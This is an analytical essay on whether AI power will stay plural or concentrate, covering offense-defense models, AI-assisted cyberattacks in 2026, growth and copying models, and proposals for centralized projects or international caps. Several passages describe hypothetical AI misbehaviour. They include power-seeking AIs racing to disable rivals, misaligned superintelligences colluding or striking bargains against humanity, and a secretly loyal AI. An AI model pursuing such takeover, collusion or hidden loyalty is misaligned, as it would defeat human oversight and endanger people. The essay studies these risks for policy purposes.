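At first, extra effort helps the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once the defender has found more than half of them, extra effort helps the defender, because few flaws remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of land invasions. Small armies leave gaps where an attacker can concentrate, while large enough armies can defend the whole front. France fortified only part of its eastern border before the Second World War, and Germany went around the fortifications.

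The model is encouraging for plurality in one respect: strong defenses limit how much danger each additional attacker adds. Suppose defenders have fixed 80 of 100 flaws, and each attacker independently finds half of all the flaws. One attacker can then use about 10 flaws, and five attackers can use about 19 between them. No number of attackers can use more than 20, because only 20 remain unfixed.

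It also makes the similarity between AI models look less harmful. If attackers and defenders use similar models, they will find the same flaws, so defenders will fix more of the flaws attackers know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that this kind of overlap favors the defender.

The model's weak point is its assumption that defenders fix every flaw they find. If computer owners install only half of the fixes, the attacker's 25 usable flaws in the middle row become 37.5, and when both sides find all 100 flaws, the attacker can use 50. The attacker then keeps gaining as both sides search harder. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, but programmers and AI systems keep writing new code, so defenders win in the long run only if they find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

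History does not settle whether AI will favor offense or defense. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) draws on a graph of conflict deaths that shows no clear long-run trend. O'Keefe replies in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* that such deaths don't measure the balance. This seems right, because an easy conquest can kill few people, while strong defenses can produce a long and bloody stalemate, as on the Western Front in the First World War.

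Improving defense only partway may also make things worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must spend heavily to deter each other and any war is large. When attack has a very large advantage, wars are likely but shorter and less destructive. The model might apply to rival AI powers with armies, but not to a small group with a virus whose members don't mind dying, because they can't be deterred.

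### Cyberattacks and cyber defense in late 2026

AI models can now break into well-defended networks on their own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. By December, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range, Zero Energy, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not plant a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt at this range.

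Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same help. The test also did not measure what defenders could do with the same models, such as searching the network for weaknesses before the attack.

Real-world attacks have increased too. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers combine cheap open models, or illegally resold access to closed ones, with software that security professionals built to test their own defenses. The FBI had already warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one such tool, Artex. On December 5, Newsweek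 reported a further FBI warning that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than 7 a day. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the figures don't show how many, and one flaw in a popular product can lead to hundreds of reports.

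The NCSC's account of how these attacks work is more reassuring. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and AI tools gave them no abilities that a typical attacker lacked. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. In minutes, it could find a forgotten password or key that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. The attacks were also easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier. The agency judged that ordinary good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen.

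This judgment supports both Buterin and Yudkowsky. The defenses exist and work, as Buterin would hope, but many organizations had not put them in place before the attacks, as Yudkowsky would expect. The NCSC's judgment predates the Zero Energy results. In December the agency called for a response to what it described as *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability*.

Defenders have used AI to fix software at a record pace. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, received fixes for more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. In early November, experts had not yet seen a similar rise in how often attackers exploited vulnerabilities. The later report of more AI-assisted attacks is consistent with this, because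 those attacks relied on old weaknesses and careless settings.

AI can also help programmers prove that a program is free of a whole class of flaws. In formal verification, programmers state a property, such as "no input makes this program read memory it should not", and write a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Writing these proofs used to be extremely slow. The proof for seL4, the core of one small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude had to fix bugs first.

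These proofs are good evidence for Buterin's view that cybersecurity will eventually favor defenders, because a proven property holds against every attacker, however intelligent. But each proof covers only the property someone chose to prove. One shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. A proof about a library also won't stop an employee from leaving a password on a public website, and programmers still have to replace the unproven software already in use.

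Attackers may keep an advantage for some time because they can automate more of their work. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarizes two reasons for this that the NCSC's Dave Chismon gave in September. An attacking AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, while a defending AI often can't tell whether its change prevented anything. And a failed attack does the attacker little harm, while a bad repair can shut down the company it was meant to protect, so a person has to approve many defensive actions. The NCSC is building a system called Cyber Shield that would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and essential services, but Chismon said that the problem of making such agents safe to act alone was still unsolved.

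### Giving defenders a head start

Developers can help defenders by giving them a strong model before anyone else gets it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Suppose attackers will eventually find 60 of a program's 100 flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers can use 48 of those flaws if defenders have fixed only 20 of the 100 by then, but 24 if a head start lets defenders fix 60.

Giving defenders access to a model first protects people by concentrating capability, at least for a while. It works only because most people, including most honest ones, don't have the model, so it fits poorly with plurality, and with d/acc in particular. A head start of a few months, followed by wide access, seems a reasonable compromise. Giving the best models only to approved defenders, with no end date, would leave the developer and its chosen partners permanently stronger than everyone else.

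Early access also protects some organizations much better than others. When a large software company fixes a flaw in an operating system, every hospital that installs the update benefits. But nobody with early access is likely to check one hospital's network for forgotten passwords, the kind of weakness attackers used in the fall of 2026. Small organizations would need help from a government or a security company, or their own access to a good enough model.

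### Why biology takes longer

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but protecting people from a new disease means installing equipment in buildings, manufacturing vaccines and testing them on volunteers. AI could speed up the design of software fixes, equipment and vaccines without doing much to speed up installation, manufacturing or testing.

Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease to a quarter, immediately telling people they are infected could cut it to a third, and strengthening the immune system could cut it to two-thirds. Together, these measures would reduce spread 18-fold. Measles is about the most contagious disease known, and in a population without immunity each case leads to roughly 15 more. An 18-fold reduction would bring that to 0.83, and the outbreak would die out because each case would cause less than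 one new case on average.

These numbers are rough guesses by someone who is not an epidemiologist, and they assume that everyone is protected. Improving the air in only half of indoor spaces would reduce spread 1.6-fold instead of fourfold. Each measles case would then lead to about two more, so the disease would keep spreading. A disease that normally spreads from one person to three others, as early Covid roughly did, would still die out. Partial protection is valuable against many diseases but might not stop one designed to be extremely contagious.

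Unknown viruses are hard to detect because ordinary PCR tests look for genetic sequences that scientists have already identified. Buterin wants devices that read all the genetic material in air or wastewater and raise an alarm about anything unfamiliar. This would make it much harder to spread a new virus around the world unnoticed, but only if enough cities had the devices and someone acted on the alarms.

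Vaccines are slower still. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and the first large vaccination campaigns in Western countries began that December. Suppose a future vaccine takes only 100 days and each round of infection takes five, which leaves time for 20 rounds. If each case leads to three more, a single case could in theory lead to more than 3 billion in the 20th round. If clean air and quick testing reduce the average to 1.2 new cases per case, the 20th round has about 38. These measures work against any airborne disease, so they give people time to make a vaccine for a new one.

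Buterin admits that his arguments do not cover mirror life. These organisms would be built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, and immune systems might not recognize them. The limit that helps defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also may not exist in biology, because defenders can find and fix every flaw in a piece of software but cannot list every possible pathogen.

### Resilience or restriction?

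In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly for defense over restricting access to powerful AI. They argue that restrictions are hard to enforce because more and more people can train capable models. Restrictions also leave society dependent on a few developers, so one leak or mistake could defeat the whole policy. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to detect attacks, limit the damage and recover.

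They also think many protections work better outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for advertising or fraud. An email service can check the sender, the links and whether thousands of identical copies were sent. It can also block the message no matter which model wrote it, including an open model with no safeguards.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which would give people time to adapt. Their case is weaker if an intelligence explosion gives one AI new abilities within months. It is also weaker for disasters people can't recover from. A bank can restore its records after a break-in and fix the weakness, but a society can't learn from a pandemic that kills most of its members.

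The evidence from 2026 supports putting resilience first in cybersecurity, where ordinary precautions stop most attacks and capable open models are already available. In biology, some restrictions seem worth their drawbacks until better defenses are in place. Kokotajlo uses murder to illustrate the general point. It would be better if everyone were impossible to kill, but body armor for everyone isn't practical, so societies look for murderers instead.

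Restrictions could apply to DNA synthesis instead of AI models. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. This would concentrate control over one dangerous step while leaving AI widely available. It would still need international cooperation, because a buyer refused by one country's companies could try another country's. An air filter, by contrast, protects the people in its building whatever other countries do.

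## Can several AI powers stay roughly equal, or will one pull ahead?

Several AI powers can stay roughly equal if followers copy the leader's advances fast enough to offset the benefits of being ahead. The leading developers were still close together in late 2026, and the lead had changed hands. That may not last, because AI has begun to speed up AI research and developers keep their strongest models to themselves.

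### Why a lead can grow

In *Balance of Power*, Buterin argues that economies of scale can let one company pull far ahead. If a company with twice its rival's resources makes exactly twice as much progress, it is still twice as large a year later. But if it makes slightly more than twice as much, the ratio grows every year until it has nearly everything. Buterin thinks this hasn't happened in the past because large organizations waste effort on internal conflict and slow communication, and because their knowledge spreads to others. He worries that software weakens both effects, because automation makes huge organizations easier to run and companies can sell the use of a product without revealing how it works.

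AI developers have further reasons to expect a lead to grow. Revenue pays for computers, which are used to train better models, which bring in more revenue. Todd (2026) estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At those rates, Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's would roughly triple every year, though no company can grow tenfold a year for long.

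Some research results are also worth more to whoever has the most computers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient, but a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Publishing that technique would help everyone and still widen the gap. (Davidson's own question is whether such techniques make an intelligence explosion less likely, and he thinks they do so only slightly.)

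A developer whose AI does much of its research can use its best model to build the next one before anyone else has access to it. Keeping the model internal also makes it harder to copy, since rivals can't learn from its answers.

Finally, when progress speeds up, the same delay becomes a larger gap in capability, and this would apply to open models. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, compares this to cyclists who spread out on a downhill stretch even though the time between them stays the same.

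### How followers catch up

Followers don't have to repeat the leader's research. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI's announcement included a graph showing that performance improved with more computing time, and the graph alone made similar models much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek then built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. Rivals can also train on the outputs of a leader's commercial model, hire the leader's staff, or take apart a chip or robot they have bought.

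China has plenty of skilled AI researchers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organizations and 32% for American ones. China also received nearly 70% of AI patents in 2024–2025, though the number of patents is a poor guide to their importance.

Copying may become harder if AI systems take over most of the research. Fewer employees would know the important details, so rivals would learn less by hiring them and spies would have fewer people to recruit. Someone could still steal the model itself, but a leader with much better AI would probably also have better computer security.

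### A toy model of growth and copying

The following toy model is an invented illustration, not a forecast or a result from the literature. Let L be the leader's capability and F the follower's. Their growth per year is

L′ = gL¹⁺ᵉ

F′ = gF¹⁺ᵉ + d(L − F)

Here g sets the basic pace of growth, e measures increasing returns, and d is the speed of copying. Without copying, both powers would grow at the same percentage rate if e = 0, whatever their size, and the larger one would grow faster if e is above 0. A value of d = 0.05 means that the follower gains about 5% of the gap each year by copying.

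Suppose the follower is a small fraction x behind. Its own growth rate is then lower than the leader's by about e·g·Lᵉ·x, while copying adds about d·x. The follower catches up only if the second amount is larger, so equality is stable only if

d > e·g·Lᵉ.

The table uses g = 0.5. The last column shows a follower that starts at 90% of the leader's capability when L = 1 and copies nothing until L = 100.

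| Increasing returns (e) | Copying needed at L = 1 | Copying needed at L = 100 | Follower's capability at L = 100, without copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any above 0 | Any above 0 | 90% of the leader's |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.079 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 42% |

If e = 0, any amount of copying eventually closes the percentage gap. If e is above 0, the amount of copying needed rises as the leader grows, so a balance that has been stable for years can become unstable even if copying doesn't decrease.

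How much the follower must copy to keep up depends heavily on e. At e = 0.1, it loses ground slowly, and a modest increase in copying would stop this. At e = 0.5 and L = 100, it would need to copy fast enough to close more than 60% of a fixed gap in five months.

The model leaves out luck, new ideas, attacks and mergers, and in it the follower can never overtake the leader. Nobody knows the real values of e and d. Any e above 0 makes L infinite after a finite time (20 years in the middle row), so the equations can only apply until something else limits growth.

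### A larger economic model

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, models two economic blocs rather than two developers. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI adoption and hardware.

Using an AI provides experience that improves it (with strength β), and a better AI encourages wider use (with strength ρ). But the follower tends to catch up, which shrinks the gaps in both quality and use. If hardware is plentiful, the leader pulls away when β × ρ is larger than the product of the rates at which the two gaps shrink. In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps shrink at a rate of 0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The lead fades because 0.005 is less than 0.0625. In another, both gaps shrink at 0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. The lead grows because 0.81 is more than 0.04, even though the AI is not improving itself.

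Sytsma then ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. Only about 20% had conditions under which the blocs would converge. The leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of simulations, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly investment responded. In 96% of those extreme cases, a lead in AI quality was self-reinforcing, as it would be in an intelligence explosion.

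These percentages are not real-world probabilities. Sytsma drew the growth rate of the quality gap evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so a lead in quality was self-reinforcing by assumption in more than 60% of the simulations. In the simulations that diverged without reaching the 100-fold mark, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

The results on countermeasures are more useful. Sytsma let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own, for instance by restricting the leader's access to chips and supply chains. The strongest response prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the extreme cases without self-reinforcing AI quality, but in only 12% of those with it. Responding earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. Rivals can apparently stop a leader that is slowly accumulating wealth and hardware, but are much less likely to stop one whose AI is already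 speeding up its own improvement.

### Could one country or company outgrow everyone else?

A country might dominate the world economy without attacking anyone. Today a rich country and a poor one can both grow by 3% a year without changing their relative sizes. Forethought argues that AI and robots might change this, because a country could use its output to build more of them, which would produce more output. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger.

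Forethought illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output. Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1. After 40 years their outputs are 10 and 1.67, so the larger economy has grown from twice to six times the size of the smaller one.

Trade makes it harder for a single country to pull ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if the other countries traded with one another, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the US could reach that share. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70%.

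Forethought considers diffusion the best objection to its argument. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services abroad. An American AI might show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and the robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban very profitable sales. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. It thinks such an effort would most likely come from the US and its allies against authoritarian countries, or from a small group that had seized power.

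The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) draws the same comparison with the Industrial Revolution and describes a policy of American AI dominance. Unlike the kind of blockade Forethought has in mind, this policy relies partly on exporting technology. Exports may make other countries dependent on American companies, but they also let those countries learn from the technology.

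A single company would have to do more in less time. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. Suppose it starts with $1 trillion and has nine months before a rival catches up. If its factories and robots doubled every month, it would succeed, reaching $512 trillion. If they doubled once a year, which was Forethought's estimate for the period just after AI reaches human level, it would reach only about $1.7 trillion. Forethought therefore thought success unlikely, but later added that an intelligence explosion might make fast enough doubling more plausible. The company would also have to keep out its government, which would have strong security reasons to step in.

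### What if the leader attacks?

An AI in the lead might not wait to outgrow its rivals. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider AIs that act on their own and seek power. The leading AI needs some time to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The rival starts later and needs time to prepare a defense. One power remains if

attack time < lag + defense time.

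Suppose a rival AI lags the leader by about 15 days, an attack takes 30 days to prepare, and a defense takes 3. The rival can defend itself after 18 days, before the leader can attack, so two powers remain. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes 6, the leader wins easily. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think attacks will take less time to prepare than defenses, and also less time than the lag between AIs. Either condition would be enough for one power to win.

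The speed of AI takeoff has no direct effect on this result, because both AIs spend the same time becoming able to act. Bostrom had argued that speed matters. In his example, a project with a six-month lead reaches superintelligence three months before its rival's AI can do most of the work of improving itself. They disagree because the newer model assumes that a finished defense works against an attacker of any strength, which is hard to believe if the attacker is far more intelligent than the defender.

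The leader also has to want to attack. It has less reason to attack if failure would bring retaliation or the loss of valuable trade. It will be more cautious if it doesn't know that it is ahead, because a stronger rival might strike while it prepares. And it has to defeat every rival. If it has a 90% chance of defeating each of five rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of defeating all five is 59%.

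Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several AI powers would be safer for humans than one. If one AI in ten is aligned, a single winner has a 10% chance of being on humanity's side, while a large group would probably include some allies. They acknowledge that a long war between AIs could kill people as bystanders. They are also unsure about adding developers, which would shorten the lags between them but make it harder to agree not to build power-seeking AIs, or to find and disable any that are built. They are more confident about making failed attacks more damaging to the attacker and keeping each AI unsure of its position, which secret internal models make easier and public benchmarks make harder.

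### Mergers, takeovers and bargains

Several AI powers can also become one through competition or mergers. Kokotajlo expects power to consolidate before people have built the defenses Buterin is counting on. The company with the best AI might drive its rivals out of business with better products, or use its political influence to arrange a merger. If its AI were misaligned, the AI might encourage this consolidation, and nobody else would have an AI good enough to build defenses against it.

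The merger part of this forecast had not come true by December 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were still separate companies. Competition authorities could block a merger among them, but a government that considered one necessary for national security could allow or even order it. The government could also direct all three companies without merging them.

AIs could end plurality by making bargains with each other, even if their owners stayed the same. In AI 2027, the leading American and Chinese AIs design Consensus-1 together as a supposed compromise between their countries. Lukas Finnveden, like Yudkowsky, thought several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate against humanity. Another commenter suggested that one of three such AIs might do better by helping humans in return for 80% of future resources than by splitting those resources equally with the other two AIs.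 A third commenter objected, much as Yudkowsky had, that humans couldn't check such a deal.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume the opposite, that AIs will fight because they can't trust each other's promises. A leader could accept concessions from a weaker AI and attack it anyway. Both assumptions are bad for a lasting balance among misaligned AIs, because the leader has a reason to attack early if they can't make binding promises, and they may unite against humans if they can. A balance has better prospects if some of the AIs are aligned and strong enough to refuse an alliance against humans.

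### What happened in 2026

The leading developers' public models remained close in capability. In November, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on its capabilities index. But on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

The lead has also changed hands. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and that OpenAI then led for a while. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, and it caught up. This is good evidence for lasting balance, because it suggests that a follower's improvements could outweigh any advantage the leader gets from being ahead.

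But Anthropic's acceleration may come mostly from AI help, which would be a more worrying cause. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI help. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

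Nostalgebraist doubted that AI help was the main cause. The speed-up resembled OpenAI's in 2024, when AI agents weren't yet good enough to explain it, so Anthropic might have adopted the same training methods later. Methods spreading between companies in this way would favor balance, whereas METR's explanation would make a growing lead more likely.

OpenAI's data give some support to METR's view. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes how well 13 OpenAI models, tested before the later stages of training, predicted text from the company's own code. On a logarithmic scale, their errors fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, or seven times as fast. OpenAI therefore seems to have sped up a second time, which is hard to explain as the late arrival of a method it already had. But prediction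 errors don't translate directly into useful abilities, and the data don't show how much of the change came from AI help.

If AI is speeding up research at both companies, they could stay close to each other while pulling away from everyone else. Two or three leaders might be enough to keep any one of them in check, but most other countries and companies would depend on those leaders.

The sources of recent progress also give mixed evidence about whether developers will stay roughly equal. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits better algorithms more than greater computing power for recent gains. This is encouraging for followers, who can copy an idea more easily than they can buy large numbers of chips. But developers can keep ideas secret. Anthropic, for example, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative when the assessment was published,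 saying that it could accelerate other developers. Kaplan also still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Current spending makes a small group of rivals more likely than a single winner. By Bloomberg's count in October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on data centers, equipment, energy and leases. Because the spending is split among five companies, none of them controls all the new computing power, but a newcomer would find it very hard to match any of them.

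Unreleased models are the largest gap in the evidence. Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's recent acceleration is clear only when its internal models are included. A tie between public models is therefore not enough to tell whether the companies' best models are equally good or one company is far ahead.

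Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a way for developers to slow down that could also keep them closer together. Each would adopt common limits based on prediction errors and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The leader would reach each limit first and have to wait, which would give the others time to catch up. Kaplan supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in using prediction errors as a limit. Prediction errors don't reflect the later training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could stay within the limit and still pull ahead.

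## Would one supervised project or an international cap be safer than several rivals?

One supervised project would probably be safer than several rivals if misaligned AI is the main danger, because nobody would have to hurry to beat a competitor. It would be more dangerous if its controllers wanted to seize power, since no rival could resist them. An international cap could slow the race while leaving several developers in business, but it needs countries willing to punish cheating that won't use that power to dominate everyone else.

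### One project for the whole world

A centralized project has sole authority to train the most capable AI in a country, a bloc or the world. It would have no reason to cut safety, because it would not face the rivals in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model. It could test a model for a year before using it, keep the weights in one well-guarded place, and stop if the tests went badly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which considers a project run by the US government, lists the freedom to turn back among its main priorities.

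In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed one project for the whole world. Only MAGIC could train AI with more than a set amount of computation. Its member countries would ban larger training runs everywhere else and order cloud companies to block them. These companies already track how much computing their customers use. Countries that stayed out or broke the rules would lose access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue as before.

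The suggested limit was 10²⁴ operations, and it would have to keep falling as methods improved. If better methods tripled what developers got out of the same computation each year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ did at the start. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that MAGIC would have to lower the limit, and that limits on computation may stop working once capable models can be trained with little computation.

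MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make them understandable and predictable. It would build stronger ones only after showing that these were safe. Its first products might be systems for medical research, with all members sharing the results. Researchers would work in separate groups on computers with no internet connection, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore.

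Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. It is a poor example, since Soviet spies obtained its bomb designs. They also concede that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one secretive facility. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This would preserve some variety in ideas without a race, though it would be less secure than a single facility.

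The member countries would enforce the ban at first. But *Taking control* (2023), which combines MAGIC with a global cap on computing, would also have MAGIC prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally. The organization with the strongest AI would then police everyone else, which is the kind of dominance plurality is meant to prevent. Export controls might stop a small country that cheated. They would do much less against China, which makes its own AI chips, and if China defected, the race would restart.

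Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how such a project could end up ruling the world without planning to. Its board would decide which instructions the AI follows. If an intelligence explosion then put that AI far ahead of everyone else's, the board would control the most powerful force in the world and could decide for itself whether to return any power to other governments.

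To reduce this danger, Forethought favors a coalition of democracies over a single government, so that the others can resist if one member turns authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, because with one vote per person a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. The arrangement would also expire after some years, and members would have to renegotiate it. An expiry date is a good idea, but it protects people only if someone can still force the board to step down.

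### Should the West have only one project?

A less ambitious plan would merge AI development in the United States and allied countries. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines how this would affect racing within the West, racing with China, the concentration of power and security against theft.

A merger would end competition between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson doubt this would help much, because regulation could also restrain separate companies. Competition also has benefits, since rivals look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers can recognize them.

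A merged project could ease or intensify the race with China, and Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that it would intensify it. Pooling all Western chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause. But China might pool its own chips, try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy could also slow the merged project. And a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it politically hard to pause, however long its lead.

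They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. A company with competitors has to sell its best models to keep its customers, while a single project could keep them to itself. The single project would also work more closely with the government, since a president can supervise one project more easily than five. Fewer outside experts would be able to discover that someone had trained the AI to be secretly loyal to a particular person. The government could require the project to share its models with companies that would adapt and sell them, but officials can cancel such a rule, whereas competition forces a company to sell its models regardless of what officials want.

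A merged project would have more money for security and fewer separate systems to protect. But it would also be a more valuable target, and it could have more staff and buildings to guard than the separate companies combined. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would help more against ordinary thieves than against China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

They tentatively conclude that centralizing would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They stress that they are very unsure, and that how well either arrangement is run probably matters more than the number of projects.

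Whether centralizing is safer depends heavily on how likely AI takeover is, which Hadshar and Davidson put below 10%. Suppose centralizing would cut the risk of takeover by a fifth but add 5 percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk is 8%, centralizing would cut it by 1.6 points, less than the 5 points of dictatorship risk it adds. If the takeover risk is 50%, the cut is 10 points and centralizing is safer. The two effects balance at 25%. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than dictatorship would favor centralizing at a lower takeover risk.

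They may also underestimate the risk of theft. If each of four companies has an independent 10% chance of having its model weights stolen, there is a 34% chance that at least one theft occurs. A merged project would be safer even if it attracted more determined thieves and its own chance rose to 20%. This comparison slightly overstates the risk from separate companies, because a thief gains less from the fourth-best model than from the best. A government could require strong security at all four, but the least careful company would still determine how easily thieves could get a frontier model.

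Having more projects also creates more chances for one of them to lose control of its AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that competing powers might accept a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind, and calls this "global Russian roulette". It contrasts this with the first atomic test, for which the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. If three powers each took a 10% risk, there would be a 27% chance that at least one lost control. Merging the Western companies would still leave China as a competitor, and if both sides took a 10% risk, the chance would be 19%. This argument supports a global limit more strongly than it supports a single Western project.

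### Stopping a bid for dominance by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a monopoly because rivals would act before it succeeded. China could watch a giant American project by satellite and would have reason to attack it, because the Americans might lose control of a superintelligence or use it against China. States can therefore deter each other from seeking a monopoly, an arrangement that Hendrycks and colleagues call mutual assured AI malfunction.

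A worried state would first spy on the project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centers' cooling or power supply, then strike the data centers with missiles. Defending against all of this would be very hard. Building a large data center underground would take three to five times as long as usual, and insiders could still sabotage it.

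To keep these threats from starting a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, and to build data centers far from cities. Inspections would help states tell a bid for dominance from an ordinary chatbot service. An AI inspector could examine a rival's code and report only whether the project had broken the rules, without revealing secrets. States might also share off-switches for dangerous projects.

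Each major power would enforce the limit for itself. If the threats worked, none would become dominant, because destroying a rival's project doesn't let a state use the rival's AI. But most of the world would depend on a few governments, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the weights of the most advanced models and large numbers of chips away from terrorists and hostile small states. The threats also wouldn't stop a government from using AI to control its own citizens.

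If one state defected, the others would sabotage it, provided they noticed in time and judged the danger correctly. METR needed Anthropic's internal data to estimate how fast the company was progressing, and a foreign spy agency would usually know less. Its government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Deterrence also sets no clear limit on how fast states may advance if they stay level, so they could all approach superintelligence without solving alignment.

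### Plan A: one ceiling for many companies

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, recommends a deal that would answer this last question. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who earlier wrote *AI 2027*, call it Plan A. The United States and China would keep AI research from accelerating into an intelligence explosion and delay superintelligence from around 2030 to about 2040.

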